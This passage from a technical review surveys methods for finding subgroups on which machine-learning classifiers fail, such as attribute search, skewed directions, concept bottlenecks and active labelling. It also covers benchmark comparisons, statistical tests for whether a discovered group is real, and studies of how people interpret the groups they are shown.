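
The first term rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises a small slice. With α = 0.95, the minority subgroup in the running dataset scores 6.5, while the broader slice "greater than 1" scores 2.0. A slice containing only one misclassified case scores −34 because it is so small. But a slice of six cases, all misclassified, scores 7.0, slightly more than the whole subgroup. A search over thousands of combinations may easily find such a slice by chance, so the user should also set a minimum slice size.

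The number of combinations grows quickly, but the search can skip many of them because adding a condition to a group can only remove cases and errors. If the group "over 70" contains too few errors to reach a good score, the search can also skip every combination that includes that condition.

Images have no such columns, so HiBug2, a method from 2025, uses a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to tag them, then searches combinations of the tags. This gives each group a readable description, but tags can't easily express how objects relate. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't show which object is hidden.

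*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses full descriptions to search for errors in object detection, where a model finds and labels the objects in an image. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, using its general knowledge and captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well each object or error fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as that score rises.

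To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark from about 12,000 images, with 21 types of detection error that experts defined. GH-ESD produced 102 conditions, of which 74 per cent matched an expert's type, and 90 per cent of the types had a match. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, which would give a reviewer far more to read. Of these, 36 per cent matched an expert's type, and 71 per cent of the types had a match.

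Two features of the test may have inflated the results. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both suggested GH-ESD's conditions and judged whether they matched the experts' types. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the expert-defined types with the correct answer, which removed the miscellaneous errors that would make the search harder in practice.

The method's rule for accepting a condition can also mistake chance patterns for real ones. It fits a line to errors and scores within many small windows, some possibly with only five cases, and uses the steepest slope. If five cases have evenly spaced scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and only the highest-scoring one is an error, the slope is 20, far above the threshold of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues report slopes near 1 in one experiment, so their windows were probably wider, but choosing the steepest of many slopes still favours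 chance patterns. A version that uses rank correlation and corrects for testing many conditions performed about equally well and is the safer choice.

### Searching for skewed directions

Dehghankar and Asudeh search numerical data without using group labels. They combine the columns into a single number for each case, which amounts to measuring its position along one direction. If most cases lie close together and a few stretch far to one side, those few may form a minority subgroup. The method measures this lopsidedness with Pearson's median skewness:

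skewness = 3 × (mean − median)/standard deviation

A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0. The 980 points of the running dataset have a skewness of 3 × (0.286 − 0.112)/1.358, or 0.38. The highest tenth of the points consists of all 80 members of the minority subgroup and about 18 members of the majority.

With two columns, an exact algorithm can check every direction. This is impractical with many columns, so the method samples cases with high and low loss and tries the directions that run from one to the other. It keeps the most skewed directions whose tails contain unusually high losses, and shows a reviewer the badly predicted cases in those tails.

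In one test, on 400 college applications, the method did not use the applicants' sex. The tail of the most skewed direction contained 40 people, about 27 of them women. The ratio of women to men was 2 in this tail and 1.1 overall, and the model's accuracy was 61 per cent in the tail and 70 per cent overall. But in a tail of 80 people the ratio was 0.8, so only about nine of the additional 40 people were women. The result therefore depends heavily on where the tail begins.

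Dehghankar and Asudeh argue that k-means failed on the same data because its clusters had ratios close to the overall one. But one of its five clusters had 27 women and 18 men, a ratio of 1.5. The skewed tail had almost the same number of women, so the advantage over k-means is small in this test.

A reviewer may not recognise the group even in a tail with a raised error rate. In all five tails that the method returned on a diabetes dataset, the proportion of women rose among the worst-predicted cases but remained below half. Dehghankar and Asudeh acknowledge that a reviewer might not notice what connected these cases. The running dataset has the same problem if the tail is too long. The minority subgroup makes up only 41 per cent of the highest fifth of the points. The groups in these tests, such as women in the college data, were also much larger than a minority subgroup usually is.

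### Using concepts and predicted attributes

A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can understand, such as a bird's size or the colour of its wings, and then predicts the label from those features alone. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use such models to connect each group of errors to specific features. They first estimate how much each concept affects the output on misclassified cases:

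(1 − c)D₀ + cD₁

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present. D₀ and D₁ measure how much the predicted label probabilities change if we set the concept to absent or present. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the largest average effects and clusters the misclassified cases by the model's predictions for those concepts. It favours clusters whose members share true concepts as well as predicted ones. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether a case belongs to it.

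In one cluster, the model labelled land birds as water birds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. About 94 per cent of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. In other clusters, the model predicted the concepts correctly but the label wrongly, which can happen when a combination is rare in the training data. For example, in a face dataset, blond men without a large nose made up about 1.5 per cent of the men, while blond women without a large nose made up about 22 per cent of the women.

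Clustering only the errors makes small groups easier to find. In the running dataset, the minority subgroup makes up 8 per cent of all cases but 69 per cent of the errors. However, this method leaves out the correct predictions, which are needed to calculate an error rate. Forty errors among 80 similar cases look the same as 40 among 4,000, so an analyst must then count the correct predictions in each group.

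CAPRA, Li and colleagues' method, suits datasets where only a few cases have recorded attributes. It learns to predict attributes such as age and image quality from the image, uses the recorded cases to adjust the predicted probabilities, and compares the classifier's error rates across the predicted groups. On eye photographs, most of the benefit came from recording attributes for 2 to 5 per cent of the data.

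The skin-lesion result described earlier came from a larger test, in which Li and colleagues ran five training methods with CAPRA's groups on each of three medical datasets. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7 to 74.5 per cent and balanced accuracy from 89.5 to 81.0 per cent. The training method in that comparison refits only the network's last layer and was already the strongest on the dataset. CAPRA can find failures only along the attributes on its list, so it is more like an audit with partly missing records than an open-ended search.

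### Asking a person during the search

A person can often recognise that two errors are alike even if an algorithm can't. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ijner and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in a search that starts with a few cases a person has marked as inside or outside a group. A simple classifier learns to predict membership, selects a case for the person to check, and learns from the answer. Repeating this finds more of the group's members without anyone reading the whole dataset.

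The researchers tested the method on online comments, using internal representations from the language model Llama 3.1. Labelling the comments the membership classifier was least certain about worked better than labelling comments at random. For the group "disagree", the best version reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, while results for the group "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. Shared vocabulary probably makes the identity groups easier to learn.

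When a group is small, a membership classifier can have high accuracy without finding any of its members. The experiment also used groups that people had already defined. The results therefore suggest that the method can extend a group someone has already noticed, but they don't show that it can discover a new one.

### Comparing methods with Precision@10

Researchers often compare slice discovery methods on datasets with known groups by using Precision@10. Each method ranks the members of every slice it finds by how strongly they belong. For a known group G and a slice S,

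precision = (members of G among the ten highest-ranked cases in S)/10

Precision@10 scores each known group by the slice that matches it best, then averages these scores. An average of 1 means that every group has a slice whose top ten examples all belong to it.

Konforti and colleagues compared six methods on concept bottleneck models. The MetaShift dataset contains photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and MNIST-Sum contains pairs of digits that the model has to add. The scores below come from models that learned the concepts first and then the labels.

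| Dataset | K-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE did best on three datasets and about as well as GEORGE on the fourth. But its concepts included the attributes that defined many of the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds, which gave it a considerable advantage. The results show that CB-SLICE works well when someone has already annotated the relevant attribute, but they provide less evidence of how well it finds an attribute that nobody thought to record.

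In their comparison for GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues report very different scores for some of the same methods. The comparison includes the method FACTS, which strengthens a model's biases before searching for slices, and the dataset NICO++, a collection of photographs in which the researchers artificially linked objects with particular settings. The NICO++ column shows scores for the strongest link.

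| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure direction | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Domino scored 1.00 on Waterbirds in this comparison but 0.72 in the other, where it scored only 0.53 with an ordinary network. Scores from different papers aren't comparable because the classifier, the validation data, the number of slices and even the task can differ. On CelebA, one comparison used a classifier for sex and the other used one for blond hair. On the new benchmark for object detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63. Giving HiBug2 the same language model as GH-ESD did not change HiBug2's score.

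Precision@10 also depends heavily on the ranking. With k = 2, k-means puts all 80 members of the minority subgroup in one cluster, but the ten cases nearest that cluster's centre (2.08) all belong to the majority, so the score for the subgroup is 0. With k = 3, the centre moves to about 3.2 and the score is close to 1.

Returning more slices can raise the score by chance. If a group makes up 8 per cent of the data, one random slice has an expected score of 0.08, but the best of 20 has an expected score of about 0.27. A fair comparison should report how many slices each method returned, or include random slices of the same number and size.

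A high Precision@10 doesn't show that the rest of the slice belongs to the matching group. On Waterbirds, 72 per cent of the ten leading cases in Domino's best slices belonged to the matching groups, but only 17 per cent of all the cases in those slices did. The corresponding figures for CB-SLICE were 78 and 70 per cent. Precision@10 also doesn't measure whether the classifier fails on the group. In the Waterbirds test by Konforti and colleagues, the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of land birds with water backgrounds, although the benchmark counts them as an error slice.

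Finally, slices with equal scores may not be equally useful for repairing a classifier. Domino and FACTS both scored 0.90 on CelebA in the GH-ESD comparison. But when Zhang and colleagues used the slices to retrain a classifier, its accuracy on the worst group was 82.7 per cent with Domino and 60.0 per cent with FACTS.

### What embeddings can miss

A classifier's embedding keeps information that helps predict the label and may suppress the rest. For example, a good chest X-ray classifier should embed sharp and blurred images of the same lung similarly. If it still fails on blurred images, clustering its embeddings may not reveal blur as the cause.

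*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) clusters images by how much of each consists of broad shading and how much of fine detail or noise, without using the classifier's embeddings. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes by nearly twice as much. The main test pooled images from four collections, so some clusters may partly reflect where the images came from. However, differences also appeared when the researchers clustered images from each outside collection separately.

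Sohoni and colleagues point out that if two subclasses with the same label had identical distributions in the embedding that the classifier uses, the classifier would perform equally well on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies some difference in the embeddings, but that difference may be too small or too scattered to form a cluster.

Jain and colleagues prefer embeddings from another network, CLIP, to the classifier's own, because the classifier may memorise its few training images of a rare group, so that new members of the group have quite different embeddings. But CLIP represents some attributes poorly, especially those that captions rarely mention. An analyst can compare results from two or three representations, and should include a simple one such as brightness or file type.

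Even a good representation can produce clusters that are unrelated to the errors. If we divide the 980 points at random into 20 groups of 49, each should contain about three errors, but the worst group will typically have six or seven by chance. That is an error rate of about 13 per cent, more than twice the average.

It is also unclear what kind of data would help when a group has no clear name. Halimi and colleagues, for example, could not readily explain their clusters by visible or demographic differences. Automatic captions can be wrong. For one slice of women's faces in the CB-SLICE study, Domino's captioning method produced "man" and another method produced "native". Someone relying on either caption could collect the wrong images.

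### Choosing a method

For tables with meaningful categories, searching combinations of attributes is the best place to start, because every result comes with a description that an analyst can check. Searching for skewed directions is worth trying when the important columns are numerical and a group might differ only in a combination of them. It should supplement the attribute search, because it can miss a group in the middle of the data, which creates no tail.

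For images, a failure direction gives a quick first look at each class, and clustering or Spotlight can then search for several separate problems. CB-SLICE is a good option if reliable concept labels already exist, and CAPRA is a good option if a small part of the data has recorded attributes. Object detection needs a method that examines individual objects, because one image can contain a missed bicycle and ten correctly labelled cars. Medical images should also be checked for differences in image quality and equipment, because the classifier's embedding may have suppressed that information.

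For text, Spotlight can search the embeddings of an existing classifier. In one test, it found that models did badly on Spanish passages in an otherwise English dataset. If someone has already noticed a few similar mistakes, active slice discovery is a more direct way to find the others. Tags such as language, topic and length are also useful, because an analyst can search their combinations like columns in a table.

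## Testing whether a group that was found is real

A search for the group with the most errors will return one even if the errors are scattered at random. Suppose that a classifier is right on 94 per cent of 1,000 test cases, and we divide the cases at random into 50 groups of 20. A group scores 80 per cent or less if it contains at least four errors. If every case has a 6 per cent chance of being an error, then

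P(at least 4 errors in 20) = 1 − (0.290 + 0.370 + 0.225 + 0.086) = 0.029

P(at least one such group in 50) = 1 − (1 − 0.029)⁵⁰ = 0.77

If we instead fix the number of errors at exactly 60, the chance is about 80 per cent. Either way, we should expect to find a group that looks at least 14 points worse than average, even though the groups differ only by luck. Real searches consider many more than 50 groups and draw group boundaries around the errors, so the worst group they find by chance will usually look even worse.

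### The winner's curse

A group chosen for its low accuracy will tend to do better on new data, because bad luck contributed to its low score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the largest of a set of noisy estimates and giving it an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval. Selection makes such an interval least reliable when the evidence is weak. The interval contained the winner's true value in less than 1 per cent of the simulated datasets when the candidates did not truly differ, in 78 per cent when the difference was medium, and in 89 per cent when it was strong.

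Summary measures of the differences between groups have a similar problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common ones, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, overstate the true differences on average. For the variance of accuracy across groups, they derive the size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

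In the example with 50 random groups, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.94 × 0.06/20, or 0.0028. The groups' accuracies therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points even though the classifier works equally well on all of them.

Subtracting the sampling variance corrects the estimate of how much performance varies between groups, but it does not correct a bootstrap interval for that estimate. Bootstrapping repeats the calculation on cases redrawn at random from the data, which adds a second round of sampling noise. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 cases, all served equally well, 95 per cent bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, even with the simple correction. After Lum and colleagues allowed for both rounds of noise, the intervals contained it 99.7 per cent of the time. They also applied the method to a classifier that predicts income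 from census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate between age groups and between racial groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1 per cent of the test set.

### How small a group a test set can reveal

The standard error of a group's accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. At 50 per cent accuracy, it is 5.6 points with 80 cases and 17.7 points with 8. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for the group of 8 it runs from about 15 to 85 per cent. This excludes the overall accuracy of 94 per cent, but only if the analyst chose the group before looking at the results. If the group is the worst of 50, a standard correction widens the interval to 3.29 standard errors, or 58 points, either way, and it no longer excludes 94 per cent.

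More generally, an interval of z standard errors excludes the overall accuracy A if

n > z² a(1 − a)/(A − a)²

The table gives the smallest n for an overall accuracy of 94 per cent.

| Accuracy in the group | Cases needed if named in advance | Cases needed if the worst of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 14 |
| 80% | 32 | 89 |
| 90% | 217 | 609 |

With 1,000 test cases and 50 groups searched, the smallest detectable group is therefore about 1.4 per cent of the data if the classifier gets half of it wrong, and 8.9 per cent if it gets a fifth wrong. These sizes are optimistic, because a group exactly this large would pass the test only about half the time. Its observed accuracy is as likely to fall above its true accuracy as below. Doubling the group's size raises the chance to roughly 80 per cent or more. The formula is also rough for groups of only a few cases.

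### Testing the group on separate data

The most direct check is to find the group in one part of the data and measure its error rate in another. The analyst has to define the group by a rule that can be applied to new cases. In the running dataset, a search of one half might produce the rule "between 2.9 and 4.1". In the other half, about 39 of the 490 cases would fit the rule, and the classifier would get about half of them wrong. Even with a standard error of 8 points, that is far above the error rate of about 6 per cent expected for a group that looked bad only by chance.

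The rule for deciding who belongs to a group must not depend on whether the classifier was right. Some search methods use errors to decide this, and if they do so again on the second half of the data, the group will have a high error rate by construction.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step, so some statisticians use all the data and correct the estimate afterwards. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) does this for clinical trials. Its correction removes most of the winner's curse, but the remaining bias can be as large as the standard error. Its guarantee covers only the subgroup the search selected, which may only approximate the true subgroup.

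Splitting the data works for error rates, because the errors in the second half are new information, but not for testing whether two clusters have different means. Suppose k-means takes a single normal group with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and splits it at zero. The two clusters have means of about −0.8 and 0.8, and an ordinary test will show a significant difference. If we assign fresh cases to the same clusters, their means will also be near −0.8 and 0.8, because the boundary creates the difference. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) demonstrated this failure of sample splitting. In biology, this can make genes seem to distinguish cell types that do not exist, as *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) points out.

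A valid test must account for the difference between groups that the clustering algorithm would produce even if no real groups existed. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) does this for k-means by comparing the observed difference only with those in datasets that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters. The test requires knowing how the data vary within a group, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds that estimating this from the same data forces a trade-off between false alarms and missed differences.

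A simpler check is to compare the clustering with clusterings of simulated data. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) draws the simulated data from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the original data. For the running dataset, we can compare the share of the total squared distance that remains within clusters. With k = 2, the share is 0.39, against 0.36 for the simulated data, so the clusters are no tighter than those found in a single normal group. With k = 3, which nearly isolates the minority subgroup, the share is 0.17 against 0.19, which suggests real structure. However, a lower share than expected shows only that the data are not one normal group, and a single skewed group could produce the same result.

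### Correcting for the number of groups searched

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups tested. With 50 groups and an overall limit of 5 per cent, the limit for each group is 0.1 per cent. A group of 20 would then need at least six errors, or an accuracy of 70 per cent or less, to pass. The number of groups tested must include every group the search considered, not only those it returned.

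Bonferroni correction limits false alarms across all searches, but its results can still be misleading for a particular winner. In one simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni-corrected 90 per cent intervals contained the winner's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate won.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep the average share of false findings among those reported at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most q times its rank divided by L, and accepts that finding and all those before it. With q = 0.10 and ten candidates, one candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.01 to pass on its own, but two can pass together if both p-values are at most 0.02.

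Many searches adjust a group's boundaries continuously, so the analyst cannot count the groups considered. The analyst can instead shuffle the errors among the cases, rerun the whole search, and record the worst group it finds. Repeating this many times shows how bad the worst group tends to be when errors are spread at random. In the running dataset, the analyst should compare the minority subgroup's 40 errors with the worst groups from these shuffled searches, not with the five errors expected by chance in a fixed group of 80.

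### A decoy-calibrated audit of a language model

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines several of these checks in a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the test cases into a discovery half and a holdout half. For each property, it computes the "lift", the error rate of the cases with the property minus that of the cases without it.

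JANUS then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the discovery cases, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and that R real properties and D decoys have a lift of at least τ in either direction. The estimated share of false findings among the R is

(L/K) × D/R

JANUS sets τ to the lowest value for which this is at most 10 per cent. If a property passes, JANUS reports it only if its lift in the holdout half has the same sign and is at least 10 percentage points.

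Repantis and colleagues first applied JANUS to a task with a known difficulty. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. In half of the 160 questions, getting from a project to its code took three lookups instead of one. The model got 58 questions wrong. Six of the ten properties passed both stages.

| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Lift in discovery, points | Lift in holdout, points |
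| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables run together as text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

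The first five groups reflect the same problem, since they all involve a long chain and have error rates close to 65 per cent. In several errors, the model returned an intermediate key, as if it had stopped before the end of the chain. The sixth group contains questions on which the model had a lower error rate.

Haiku got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, a public benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. It got 59 of 115 wrong on a sample of shorter questions from LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents. None of the 7 eligible properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed the discovery stage. SliceLine, which searches combinations of properties, still returned groups with error rates of up to 57 per cent on MuSiQue and 93 per cent on LongBench v2.

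In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a discovery lift of at least 10 points, but only one exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys. That property also failed, because its lift shrank from −36 points in discovery to −5 in holdout.

The decoys had no advantage over older methods. Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 and the same holdout check confirmed the same six properties and nothing on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding would be false, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5 per cent of trials with the LongBench v2 settings, against 1.4 per cent for Benjamini–Hochberg, probably because 100 decoys are too few for 41 properties. A property can pass on its own only if no decoy matches its lift. If each decoy has a 1 per cent chance of matching it, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 will.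 Using 1,000 decoys reduced false confirmations from 8.4 to 3.7 per cent in a paired test.

The empty results are weak evidence that no patterns exist. In simulations where half the cases had a single real property that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the property less than 10 per cent of the time. For JANUS to confirm it 80 per cent of the time, the property had to raise the error rate by about 37 points with the MuSiQue settings and 47 points with the LongBench v2 settings.

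Repantis and colleagues give a formula for planning the size of a holdout set. If a group has a share π of the cases, an error rate of p₀ + δ against p₀ elsewhere, and must show a lift of at least c, the number of holdout cases needed is about

n = (z²/(δ − c)²) × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

where z is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of passing. Take a group with an error rate of 17 per cent against 2 per cent elsewhere, and c = 0.10. If its share is 8.2 per cent, the holdout set needs about 490 cases. If its share is 1 per cent, it needs about 4,000. Both sets contain about 40 members of the group, so the number of members matters far more than the total. The group would also have to pass the discovery stage, which the formula ignores.

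### Judging coherence when the true groups are unknown

A group can have a high error rate in fresh data and still be a mixture of unrelated cases. Precision@10 can check coherence only against known groups. Yu, Zou and colleagues object in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that this check depends on the quality of the recorded attributes. A method gets no credit for finding a real pattern that nobody recorded.

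Their alternative, manifold compactness, needs no recorded attributes. It links each case to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding, and scores a group S as

MC(S) = (number of links from members of S to other members of S)/(size of S)

For the running dataset with k = 10, the 80 members of the minority subgroup score close to 10, the maximum, while 80 points chosen at random score about 0.8. The 58 errors as a group score about 3.5, because those in the minority subgroup are close to one another and the rest are scattered. But 80 consecutive points from the middle of the majority would score about 9.6, so a high score shows only that a group's members lie close together, even if nothing separates them from the points around them. A set of near-duplicate photographs would also score highly.

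Yu and colleagues tested the measure on CelebA, with groups defined by sex and hair colour. Compactness rose whenever they narrowed a group, for example from all blond people to blond men, but variance, a more familiar measure of spread, did not always fall. They also built MCSD, a method that searches for groups with both high loss and high compactness. They compared it with three other methods on 886 prepared tasks involving misleading correlations, rare subclasses or wrong labels.

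| Method | Precision@10: correlation, rare, wrong labels | Compactness: correlation, rare, wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlight | 32%, 29%, 43% | 4.8, 2.7, 4.2 |
| Domino | 36%, 53%, 52% | 4.1, 4.1, 5.5 |
| PlaneSpot | 26%, 18%, 29% | 2.9, 1.6, 3.3 |
| MCSD | 47%, 61%, 61% | 6.2, 7.8, 8.7 |

MCSD unsurprisingly leads in compactness, since that is what it maximises. Its lead in Precision@10 is better evidence. The two measures rank the four methods in the same order, except that Spotlight and Domino swap places on the correlation tasks. This agreement supports using compactness where no groups are known, although the comparison relies on the kind of planted groups that Yu and colleagues criticise.

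Bissoto and colleagues, whose X-ray and skin-lesion results appear above, fitted Domino's groups on validation data and then assigned test images to them without using the test labels, so the method could also monitor a classifier after release. They judged the groups by the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy and by purity, the share of a group that has its most common recorded attribute. When computing purity, they added a constant to the group's size so that tiny groups would not score high by chance. With a constant of 10, for example, a group whose members all share an attribute scores 0.44 if it has 8 members and 0.89 if it has 80.

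The researchers first tested the method on chest X-rays with two kinds of artificial mark added, both correlated with disease. An audit based on only one mark missed the larger differences in accuracy caused by the other. The method's groups captured those differences, even though it had no information about either mark. A setting controls how much the classifier's predictions influence the grouping. As the researchers increased it, the accuracy gap widened before purity began to fall, so they chose a value just below that point.

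On the original X-rays, the gap between groups near 90 per cent accuracy and groups below 60 per cent is too large for the search alone to have produced. If the images had been split at random into fifteen equal groups of about 1,485, we would expect a gap of only about 3 points between the best and worst groups at 90 per cent accuracy. What the images in the weak groups have in common is less clear. The groups had low purity for sex, age and ethnicity, but their images could still share a feature that nobody recorded.

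### Controlled tests of search methods

Researchers can count the failures a search misses only if they know all of the model's failures. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created such models using computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained each network to detect whether a picture contained a square, but gave it wrong labels for chosen combinations of features, such as a square together with a blue circle. The network learned to fail on these "blind spots" and was about 99 per cent accurate on other pictures.

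A returned group counted as correct if at least 80 per cent of its members came from one blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if the correct groups together covered at least 80 per cent of it. The researchers ran similar tests on photographs from the COCO collection, with both thresholds lowered to 50 per cent.

| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
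| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions, then clusters them together with the classifier's confidence. Even PlaneSpot missed about half the blind spots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. The false-group rates make the methods look better than they are, because they exclude every test in which a method found nothing. There is no such rate for the photographs, because the networks may also have had failures that nobody planted.

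All the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had two or three instead of one, often because they merged several into one group. Most also did worse on blind spots defined by more features, which are rarer. Tests with one broad planted failure therefore overstate how well a method works, including on minority subgroups. Two versions of Spotlight with different settings had nearly the same average score but differed markedly in how well they found narrow and broad blind spots, and someone who doesn't know the true failures can't tell which version to use. Failures created by deliberate mislabelling may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

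### What people conclude from a discovered group

Someone usually has to look at a discovered group and describe what its members share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the beliefs people form this way are correct. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer science students. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the network's errors. Each student described 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them.

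The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching images for each. Of the rest, 73 per cent were correct for Domino, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, because the researchers used CLIP to find matching images and Domino also builds its groups from CLIP embeddings. The study also provides little evidence about rare groups, because it left out descriptions with few matching images.

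A group that was easy to describe was no more likely to lead to a correct belief. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. This is because these methods look for errors and may return only the failures from a group that the classifier mostly handles well. In the running dataset, about six of the majority's errors lie between 0 and 1. The description "between 0 and 1" fits all of them, but the classifier is right on 98 per cent of the roughly 300 cases in that range.

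People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group. For the groups from the two search methods, all three gave the same description in only 25 per cent of cases and three different descriptions in 30 per cent. An analyst could therefore ask several people to describe a group and test every description.

Most later user studies do not test whether participants' conclusions are correct. In the one for *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but the study did not check whether what they learned about the model was true. *VLSlice* (2023) reports that many participants labelled a group too broadly, calling it "formal wear" when it contained only masculine-looking people in suits. Any conclusion about formal clothing in general would have been unsupported.

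*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that collects all the cases that fit a description, so that an analyst can compute the error rate across those cases. Engineers may need persuading to use such a tool. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers at a technology company for *VibE* and found that they seldom tested their explanations of a model's errors and often went straight to changing the model, the data or the measure of success.
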